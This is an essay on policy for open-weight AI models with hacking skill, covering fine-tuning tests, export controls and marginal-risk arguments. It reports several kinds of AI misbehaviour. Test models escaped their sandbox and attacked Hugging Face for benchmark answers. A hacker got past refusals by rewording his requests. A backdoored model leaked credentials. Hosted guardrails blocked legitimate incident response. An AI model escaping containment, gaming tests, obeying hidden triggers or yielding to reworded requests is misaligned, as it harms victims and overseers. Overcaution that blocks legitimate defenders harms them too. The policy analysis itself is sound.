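The January rule relied on a count of computing operations and no test of what a model could do. For hacking, this is a poor proxy. The processors that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so 2.1 million processor-hours amount to no more than

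2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

That is less than a sixth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered gpt-oss-120b even if OpenAI had kept it closed and it had been excellent at hacking. The two GLM models share a base model, yet GLM-5.3 is far better at exploiting flaws. A rule that counts the computing used for the base model would treat them as identical, but a capability test would show the difference. These cases give people who favour control a good argument for basing it on tests.

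The commerce department considered the question directly in 2024, after an executive order of October 2023 asked it to study models with widely available weights. The order defined dangerous dual-use models to include those that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, even if their developers had added safeguards against misuse.

The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the evidence justified it, which could include restricting access to certain models.

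This was advice, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. The advice is still the most developed official account of how evidence about open weights could lead to a restriction. The evaluations of GLM-5.3 are the kind of evidence it asked the government to collect. The next step is to set the level of hacking skill at which the government should act, and nobody has done that publicly.

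### Where governments stood in late 2026

The Trump administration has favoured open-weight models from American companies and treated Chinese ones with suspicion. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to publish weights and promised a supportive environment for open models. According to NIST, the plan also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 therefore fit a policy of informing people about foreign models, and they came with no order to stop anyone from using those models.

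In December, InfoCom still described Trump as opposed to strict regulation on the grounds that it could slow American progress and let China catch up. In July, Amodei had mentioned a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Such a ban would differ from an export control because it would restrict the lawful users of a foreign model, and criminals would have little reason to obey it.

The closest US example of an actual control involved a closed model. In June 2026 Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). The government could do this because Anthropic ran the model on its own systems and could switch it off. Nobody outside the company held the weights, so the question of what outsiders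 could make the model do by fine-tuning it did not arise. The newspaper reported that the suspension made developers and businesses doubt the reliability of American AI, which gave GLM-5.2 an opening.

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them before release and to describe how their tests allowed for later modification by others. It would also have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of enabling critical harm, including very costly cyberattacks on infrastructure. An alarming result from a fine-tuning test could therefore have stopped a release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

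European Union law provides the most direct route from a test to a restriction. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its open-source exemptions do not cover such models. Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The European Commission can carry out its own evaluation and, since August 2026, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would stop the developer from offering the weights in Europe, but it would not affect existing copies.

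China has begun to treat AI cyber capability itself as something to control. In October, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on AI tools for cyber operations, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The proposal covers 23 AI technologies. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Some exports would require advance registration until the catalogue is final.

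The final catalogue may clarify how this would apply to a general model that anyone can download, which is the important question. The Chinese government has direct authority over Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have produced most of the strongest open-weight models. A Chinese rule that covered published weights would do far more to limit the spread of these models than anything Washington could adopt alone.

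No government is publicly known to have restricted a model's weights because of a fine-tuning test. The US rule relied on computing power, and China's proposal relies on categories of technology. The British government has mainly tested models, through UK AISI. The published government evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 measured the models without training them to attack.

### From a test result to a restriction

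Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on more than the test. A rough way to set out the reasoning is

value of restriction = q × m × w × H − C.

H is the expected harm if attackers obtain a model with the dangerous skill, and C is the total loss the restriction causes, including losses to researchers, businesses and defenders. The probability that someone could give this model that skill is q, and m is the share of H that attackers could not have caused with other tools. The share of that added harm that the restriction would prevent is w.

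With invented values of 0.9 for q, 0.3 for m and 0.2 for w, the restriction would avert 5.4% of the harm at stake. Being certain that the model has the skill (q = 1) would raise this only to 6%, while doubling w would raise it to 10.8%. So once a test has produced a clear positive result, more testing adds little to the case for restriction, which then depends mostly on m and w.

For GLM-5.3, q is already high for building working exploits with little human help. This skill is close to one of the ways a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold, which is automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. q is lower for breaking into a well-defended company unaided, because the evaluators worked in isolated environments with no active defenders. Nobody has yet published the evidence needed to support a restriction aimed at preventing such break-ins.

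A worst-case fine-tuning test is most useful for a model that appears harmless before fine-tuning. If the original model already exceeds the threshold for restriction, further training cannot change the decision. If only a fine-tuned copy exceeds it, the test has revealed a danger that ordinary evaluation would miss, and a government relying on the original model's score would have allowed the release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for such a danger and did not find one.

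Estimating m requires a comparison with the tools that attackers can already use. The evidence on GLM-5.3 is better than OpenAI's evidence on gpt-oss because Anthropic ran other open-weight models on its internal benchmark, and they all failed. An increase from zero to 4% is small in absolute terms, but it means that GLM-5.3 offered something on these tasks that the other open models tested did not. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors.

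That conclusion is about capabilities, and harm is harder to infer. Benchmarks do not measure how many criminals have the patience to use the model, or how many targets have flaws that it can exploit before someone repairs them. Tom's Hardware also objects that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. A home computer certainly could not do it. DeepLearning.AI gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of four 80-gigabyte processors, and the work itself would need more. But even eight such processors would cost only $16 an hour to rent at the two dollars per processor-hour that Wallace and colleagues assumed, so the computing requirement would stop a casual amateur but hardly slow an organised group.

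The weakest factor for GLM-5.3 is w, largely because of timing. The US government could not have trained the model before Z.ai published the weights, because it did not have them. The assessment of Kimi K3 is an example of what an outside government can do before release. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, when Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. They had to limit their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they did not train it. They reported that its safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights anyway, and neither government had any authority over the company.

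A government has more power over developers in its own country. It can demand the weights before publication, have someone train them for cyberattacks, and forbid the release. This makes w larger for an American model, but m tends to be smaller because attackers who cannot get that model can download a Chinese one of similar skill. The case for a national restriction is therefore strongest when a model is well ahead of every open alternative. For the United States, that would mean an open release close to the level of its best closed models.

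Even then, a restriction on one developer only delays attackers until another publishes something as good. Had Moonshot kept Kimi K3 closed, attackers would have waited about a month for the stronger GLM-5.3. A month's delay can still be useful. Anthropic says that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while it restricted Mythos Preview, and each repair reduces what a later open model can exploit. Supporters of restrictions would need to show that defenders would use the delay this way, and that the next open model was not already a few weeks from release.

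A fine-tuning test can support part of this case. It provides direct evidence about q, and it can help estimate m if the evaluators give the best existing open models the same attack training. It provides no evidence about w, which depends on where the developer is, how early the tester gets the weights, and how soon someone else will publish an equally good model.

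## The case for open release even when tests find real skill

A worst-case fine-tuning test measures how much a model could help an attacker. Supporters of open release argue that the same model may help defenders just as much, but no developer has tested that benefit as thoroughly. If the supporters are right, a government that acts on the attack score alone could restrict a model that does more good than harm.

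### The letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers dated 24 July. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 signatories in the first days, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. They include Google, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights, and notes that OpenAI signed it later.

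Most of the letter is about economic issues such as cheaper access, more competition, and customers' control over their own data. On security, the signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders can breach or misuse them and may not notice the models' failures.

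The signatories give no figures for how much open models help attackers or defenders, and many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells processors that run the models, and Hugging Face distributes them.

They also ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". No pre-release test can meet that standard, because it can only show skill, and any harm would come later.

The letter's opening comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. When volunteers repair a flaw in an open-source program, the companies that run it want the repaired version, but a criminal who misuses an open model prefers to keep the version without the new safeguards. Microsoft and Nvidia conceded part of this in October. Their joint guidance describes safeguards run by a provider as "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's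 *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

### Hugging Face and the models that refused

The signatories had a recent example from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym with the models' safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes how the models found a zero-day flaw in their only connection to the internet, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face in search of the benchmark's answers. They exploited flaws in the company's dataset processing to run their own code, collected credentials and moved through its internal systems.

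Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to hosted frontier models, whose guardrails blocked it because it contained real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

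The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

The case shows that a provider's guardrails can keep a legitimate defender from getting help when it is urgently needed, and that an open model was already good enough to help. It also supports the signatories' point about closed models, since the attackers were closed models whose owner had turned off their safeguards. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes Nvidia making the same argument, that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems".

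The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for publishing models with strong attack skills. Reading logs is a different job from building exploits, and GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. Hugging Face needed a competent model that was willing to help, but it may not have needed one skilled enough at attacks to worry an evaluator. It probably could have done the work without a model, though that would have taken days. Hugging Face is also an AI company with processors and specialists at hand, which most victims don't have.

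The immediate obstacle was also a refusal policy, which a provider can change. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the work. He said this on 19 July, before Moonshot had published K3's weights, so if the claim is right, the difference was in which requests the hosted services refused.

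Critics therefore answer that developers can identify trusted security teams in advance and relax refusals for them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This might have prevented Hugging Face's lockout if the company had been on the list before the attack began. But the credentials would still have left the company, and it would have depended on a provider whose service can stop overnight, as Fable 5's did in June. These two objections are the supporters' best arguments for open release, and they apply to any organisation whose logs hold secrets.

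Running a model privately has its own dangers. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open-weight Qwen model. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding agent, the model leaked the project's credentials. A security team that downloads a tampered copy in a hurry could make its situation worse, which is one reason Hugging Face advises vetting a model before an incident.

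In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, George Balston estimates that renting the hardware for Kimi K3 costs £31,000 to £34,000 a month. At that rate, four days would cost about £4,000 to £4,500. A medium-sized company could afford this in an emergency if it had someone who could set the model up, but a dental practice or a village school would still depend on outside help.

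### Hacking skill in ordinary programming models

Supporters also object to using a hacking threshold at all. Repairing programs and attacking them draw on much of the same knowledge, so a developer that only wants a better programming assistant may end up with a model that is also better at hacking. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, expected this of a new coding version of Kimi before seeing any independent test of it. Z.ai similarly attributes GLM-5.3's hacking skill to general training.

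If programming and hacking skill rise together, a rule against publishing models above some level of hacking skill will eventually cover good programming models that nobody designed for attacks. Their developers could comply only by keeping them closed or making them worse at programming.

A government could restrict fewer models by setting its threshold on writing working exploits instead of finding flaws. Finding flaws is useful to anyone who maintains software, while turning a flaw into a working attack is further from everyday programming. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them. However, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on exploitation as GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, so a developer could cross the exploitation threshold soon after the discovery threshold. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious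 or to test their own systems.

In biology, a developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did to some extent for gpt-oss. Most users lose little if a model knows less about making viruses more dangerous. It is harder to see what to leave out to prevent hacking. Any course on C programming should explain memory errors, and the public record of a repaired flaw shows both the mistake and the correction. A developer could drop detailed guides to exploitation, but the model would still learn how programs break from ordinary code. Filtering also works mainly on the text a model first learns from, whereas GLM-5.3 gained its advantage over GLM-5.2 in later training.

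Building resistance to harmful fine-tuning into the weights does not work yet either. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, users can defeat current methods within minutes, using a few dozen training examples.

A developer has no reliable way to publish a strong programming model without its hacking skill. Supporters conclude that a strict hacking threshold would amount to a ban on the best open programming models. Critics can accept that argument and still conclude that developers should keep those models closed. The two sides disagree about how much open programming models are worth and how much damage attackers would do with them, and a fine-tuning test measures neither.

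### The record of criminal use

If open models were already causing serious harm, one would expect criminals to be using them. Balston regards open-weight models as a new kind of risk, but he writes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. His examples include a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud until OpenAI disrupted it.

The pattern may reflect what investigators can see, since developers can monitor only the models they host. If s is the share of criminal use that involves open models, and c and o are the chances that a case involving a closed or an open model comes to light, the share of documented cases that involve closed models is

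(1 − s)c / [(1 − s)c + s·o].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators document 10% of cases involving closed models and 1% of those involving open ones. If criminals used both kinds equally, 91% of the documented cases would involve closed models. Even if criminals used open models four times out of five, the figure would be 71%. Criminals could therefore be using open models heavily even if most documented cases involve closed ones, though such a record is not evidence that they are.

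When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it had studied the intruder's actions in detail but still could not tell whether the model behind them was closed or open. OpenAI supplied the answer because, it says, its own security team had noticed the unusual activity. If the intruder had been running open weights privately, no developer would have had records to check.

Evidence from an attacker's own computer is more informative, because it does not depend on a provider's monitoring. Uren describes how researchers at OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions, and the models researched exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected data. He told them he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and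 Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got past the objection by rewording his request.

That is fewer than one flag per hundred sessions, for a man who had little skill and harmed real victims. Newer Claude models then blocked much of Hugging Face's legitimate work. The two cases involved different models and requests, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they support Uren's view that a model cannot distinguish security work from crime without information about who is asking. The first case also suggests why criminals might not bother with open models, since closed ones did what this man wanted.

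The evidence from open models is thinner. The Italian news report *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili* describes a criminal's agent that Palo Alto Networks caught using a DeepSeek model. The agent found 84 servers running Langflow, downloaded a published exploit, failed to make it work, chose a different program to attack and failed again. The agent did in minutes what would normally take hours. DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing their weights, so the attacker may have used a hosted service rather than the downloaded weights.

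Criminals also seem to have made only modest use of open models. In RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that AI has not yet fundamentally changed cybercrime, and that criminals usually innovate when they lose an old source of income. A gang whose existing methods still make money has little reason to spend tens of thousands of pounds a month running a large model.

Renting from a hosting company is cheaper. Balston reviewed the published documentation of five such hosts and found no filter that applied to every request, although hosts may monitor their customers in ways they do not document.

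The low numbers so far are mild evidence that criminals did not need open weights before mid-2026, but they are a poor guide to what comes next. Balston wrote roughly three weeks after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so nearly all of the record he described dates from when open models were weaker.

### Whether defenders can keep up

The signatories assume that broad access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Replying on behalf of Anthropic three days later, Amodei wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely, and that rigorous testing before release should settle such questions. His example was biology, where an attacker might quickly produce a dangerous virus while defenders need years to respond. Defenders are better placed in software, because a developer can often fix a flaw in days and send the fix to everyone at once.

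Users still have to install it, and an attacker needs only one who has not. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, reports a campaign against servers running Node.js, a common platform for web software, that hit more than 400 organisations. Suppose that 400 organisations each have a 99% chance of installing a repair in time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them fails is

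1 − 0.99^400 ≈ 98%.

The attacker almost certainly finds a victim, but on average only four of the 400 are exposed, and without the repair all of them would be. If open models help defenders repair more software sooner, total harm can fall even though some attacks always succeed. The argument about the single unpatched target is strongest where one break-in would be a disaster, as at a power grid or a water company.

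Speed matters more than how many flaws each side finds. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3-Flash needed only eight hours to build an exploit from public information about known flaws. A hospital that installs updates once a month would be exposed for weeks. Uren reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation.

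A burst of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", led Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, to reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He describes reported vulnerabilities rising exponentially and emergency responders under strain. But he thinks the strain looks like "the system working", as more people join the effort to repair the internet.

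Rising counts of recorded flaws could mean that either defenders or attackers are ahead, because a flaw is recorded no matter which side found it first. To tell which side is ahead, researchers would need to know when a fix for each flaw became available, when most users had installed it, and when attackers first exploited the flaw. They would then have to compare the gaps between these dates before and after a capable open model appeared. Neither the signatories nor Amodei cites such figures.

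Without them, the fact that nobody can withdraw published weights is a reason to wait. Supporters answer that waiting also leaves defenders without the model. Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "unwinnable" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own and private systems, to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He concedes that this will be "a heavy lift".

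## Should a release be judged by what it adds or by what it can do?

Uren's advice to prepare for a world of powerful open models assumes that attackers will get such models whatever any one developer decides. If so, a developer that keeps its own model closed prevents little harm. The same reasoning supports judging a release by what it adds (its marginal risk) instead of by everything it can do (its absolute risk).

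Judging a release by its marginal risk had wide support before OpenAI tested gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment published in January 2025, describes a "high-level consensus" in favour of comparing open models with existing alternatives, such as closed models and other technologies. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because, according to Wallace and colleagues, a developer has few useful ways to intervene once the weights are public.

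That reason can also support the opposite view. A developer that cannot intervene after release also cannot correct a mistaken comparison, and the weights will still be in circulation when the comparison is out of date.

### When a comparison is fair

A comparison with a reference model supports a claim about marginal risk only if attackers can use the reference model and the evaluators try as hard to draw out its abilities as they do the new model's. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 falls short on both conditions, and the two shortcomings bias the result in opposite directions.

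Attackers could use o3 only for as long as OpenAI let them. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can keep running it after OpenAI has retired o3, and the marginal risk of gpt-oss would then be higher than on the day of release. Hosted models can become unavailable quickly, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 therefore understates the risk of the release, at least from attackers who need privacy or a dependable tool.

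A hosted model's safeguards also affect how much of its skill attackers can use. In tests that used tricks to get past refusals, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI measured Astra's published hacking results with the access it reserves for approved defenders, which few attackers could get. Compared with those results, almost any open model would look harmless to its developer. A fairer test would score the reference model with its safeguards on, while evaluators try to get past them.

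The difference in elicitation makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI trained only gpt-oss for hacking, so any lead it had shown over o3 might have come from that training. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues likewise did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst-case abilities. They say they lacked the capacity to train every comparison model. As a partial remedy, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much browsing or fine-tuning might add.

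Comparing a new model that has had attack training with a rival that hasn't can mislead when the new model scores higher. Suppose a developer's model scores 30% after attack training and an untrained rival scores 20%. If the same training would raise the rival's score to 32%, the ten-point lead comes entirely from the training, and the developer might hold back a model that adds no cyber capability beyond the rival's.

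Nobody has measured how large either error is for gpt-oss, so there is no basis for assuming they cancel out. Comparing its hacking scores with those of other open-weight models, as Meta had done for Llama 3, would have avoided the first error.

### How small increases add up

Even if each comparison is fair, judging releases by what they add can allow a dangerous series of releases. Suppose a rule lets a developer publish a model if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open model on a set of CTF challenges. The best open model scores 20% at the start. The first new release scores 25%, so the next may score 30%. If each release gains the full 5 points, the sixth scores 50%, which is 30 points above the starting level, and every developer has obeyed the rule. If experts believed that a score of 45% marked a serious danger, the fifth release would already have reached it.

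Wallace and colleagues warn about gradual increases in risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that increases which look acceptable one at a time can compound into a substantial total risk.

Drift does not require a written allowance of 5 points, because an imprecise test creates one. If two models each solve about 30% of 100 challenges, and each model tries every challenge once, the difference between their scores must exceed roughly

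1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.13, or 13 points,

before it is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. This treats the two results as independent. Evaluators can detect smaller differences by repeating attempts and comparing the models challenge by challenge. But a developer that publishes whenever it finds "no significant difference" is allowing itself whatever increase its test is too weak to detect.

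One remedy is to also compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on 1 January of a given year. In the example, the sixth release would score 30 points above that baseline. But attackers already have the fifth model, so the sixth adds only 5 points to what they can do.

Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on who is deciding. The developer of the sixth model controls only its own release, so 5 points is a reasonable measure of what its decision changes. A government that sets the rule for all six developers decides whether the whole series of releases happens, so it should consider the 30 points. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the level at which a release is acceptable. After such a review, a developer can hold back its own next model but can't stop other developers from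 releasing theirs.

### How quickly a reference model ages

The limit drifts upward faster when the reference is the best closed model, because it rises every time a company releases a better one. OpenAI's own models show how fast this can happen.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's findings on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | Below High; later the reference for gpt-oss |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 27% on CTF challenges |
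| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% on CTF challenges; still below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | First model treated as High |
| September 2026 | Astra | First model designated Critical |

The CTF scores come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Results on the cyber ranges changed just as much. GPT-5 failed the four original scenarios for which OpenAI lists its results, and the newer model passed all four, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). These appear to be four of the five ranges on which gpt-oss and o3 scored zero. The card gives no result for the fifth.

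Part of the improvement came from longer runs. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can continue a task after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, and OpenAI let it use up to ten windows. Irregular tested the same model without making full use of this feature and found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. Both models solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, but GPT-5 solved 11 of 17 medium challenges and one of six hard ones, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine medium challenges and no hard ones. A developer using Irregular's result as its reference would have set a much lower reference level than one using OpenAI's.

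OpenAI also changed the tests, replacing its CTF challenges in July 2025 and adding four ranges that November. A developer therefore cannot compare a new model's score with a reference model's old score. It has to rerun the reference model on the current test.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks. The evidence for Astra's Critical rating was firmer. Working with experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the benchmark's answers in training, so it tested Astra on 20 newer flaws, and Astra used two zero-days during those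 tests.

According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos. That difference is too small to show which model was better.

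At this speed, the date of a comparison can decide its result. An open model that could pass the same four ranges as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been far ahead of o3 in August 2025, and a rule against exceeding the best closed model would have blocked it. By the end of November, the rule would have allowed the same model.

The rule might still be right if the closed model attackers gained in those three months had been as useful to them as the open model, but OpenAI monitored it. As the company's models grew more capable, it restricted them more. It released GPT-5.3-Codex with automated monitoring and kept the model's advanced cyber features for trusted users, and it limited Astra's most advanced skills to a small group of testers. The strongest closed models are therefore becoming a worse guide to what attackers can use, while their scores allow more and more open releases under the rule.

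### How far open models lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the British institute AISI's first public estimate of this gap. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had selected as likely leaders among open-weight models when they came out. It compared each with closed models to estimate how much earlier a closed model of similar skill had appeared.

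The study's main evidence came from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, web attacks, reverse engineering, and finding and exploiting flaws. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model made five attempts at each task, using up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

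GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert level had only eight tasks, too few to conclude much. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used simulated networks, including the 32-step company network on which evaluators later tested Kimi K3. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in hacking.

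AISI concluded that the best open models lagged by four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it handled long tasks badly, and the networks had no active defenders. AISI did not specially tune the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

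The gap also depends on the skill. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while The Decoder reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% on the same test. A single overall figure, such as CAISI's four-month figure for GLM-5.3, could hide differences just as large.

### What the lag means for claims about the frontier

Developers often defend a release by saying that it does not advance the frontier. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, that claim will be true of nearly every open release when the comparison includes closed models. It would stay true however dangerous open models became, as long as closed models kept their lead.

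GLM-5.2 did not advance the overall frontier when Z.ai released it, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead. But it was the most capable open-weight model AISI had tested for hacking, and on AISI's narrow tasks it matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had treated as High. This does not prove that GLM-5.2 was High, because AISI's tasks do not measure OpenAI's threshold and OpenAI's rating was a precaution. Still, OpenAI had thought a model of about that skill needed monitoring and access controls, which Z.ai could not impose on published weights.

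AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar skill becomes available without the same safeguards. An open release that leads other open models ends that period for the skills it has. For attackers who cannot get past a hosted model's safeguards, the relevant frontier is therefore the best open model.

Models with equal scores can also differ in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, using the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 45 times as often for the same money. The difference was much smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may vary. But if repeated attempts matter as much as OpenAI's estimates suggest, an open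 model that only matches an older closed one could still let an attacker do much more for the same money.

### The defence of marginal risk

A strong argument for judging releases by marginal risk is that a rule based only on absolute risk would block releases that add no risk. If a government had set an absolute threshold just below GLM-5.3's level after Z.ai published the weights, it would have stopped its own developers from releasing an equally capable open model. Attackers would have kept using GLM-5.3, and companies that needed to run a model privately would have had to use the Chinese model or a weaker one.

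Tse and colleagues also argue that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They propose the most intensive testing for releases beyond the closed frontier, standard evaluations for those level with it, and only lighter measures for those well below it. After Astra, a model could be well below the frontier and still be High, so a model that could do serious damage might get the lightest scrutiny. Their framework partly guards against this with fixed "red lines" at which a developer suspends release, regardless of what other models can do.

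Matching an existing model's score is also not enough to show that a release changes nothing. The new model may be as skilled as the older one but small enough to run on a single processor. It would then reach people who could not afford to run the larger model, so its marginal risk could be considerable.

Absolute thresholds also depend on circumstances. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and a model that can break into most company networks today may fail once those companies fix the flaws it exploits. Tse and colleagues allow that whether a capability is acceptable can depend on how good a society's defences are. A fixed score would need regular review, as a reference model does.

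### What evidence would decide

The two standards lead to different answers when a model is dangerous but no more so than one already public, and when it is well below the danger line but clearly ahead of other open models. Evidence about how attackers behave would help show which answer is right.

The most direct evidence would come from attackers who lose access to a hosted model. OpenAI and Anthropic close the accounts of people they catch misusing their models, and investigators could try to find out what those people do next. If most move to another tool within days and continue as before, existing tools are good substitutes, and marginal risk describes the situation well. If many give up or become much less effective, closed models are poor reference models, and an open release adds more than a comparison of scores suggests.

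Researchers could also study what happens after the release of a model, such as GLM-5.3, that is more capable than other open models but not more capable than the best closed ones. If attacks using newly written exploits rose after Z.ai published the weights, the comparison with closed models would have missed a real increase in harm. Closed models were improving at the same time, so a before-and-after count would not be enough. Researchers would have to check whether attacks rose more on software that GLM-5.3 is good at attacking than on other software.

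Harm may rise steadily with a model's skill or jump at a certain point. If it rises steadily, regulators could set one limit on the total for all releases and count each release against it. If harm jumps once a model can finish an attack without help, a 5-point gain that takes a model past that point could matter more than a 20-point gain below it, and regulators would need a fixed threshold. Studies of human attackers working with models of different strength would help show which is true, because a person may be able to finish an attack that a model leaves incomplete.

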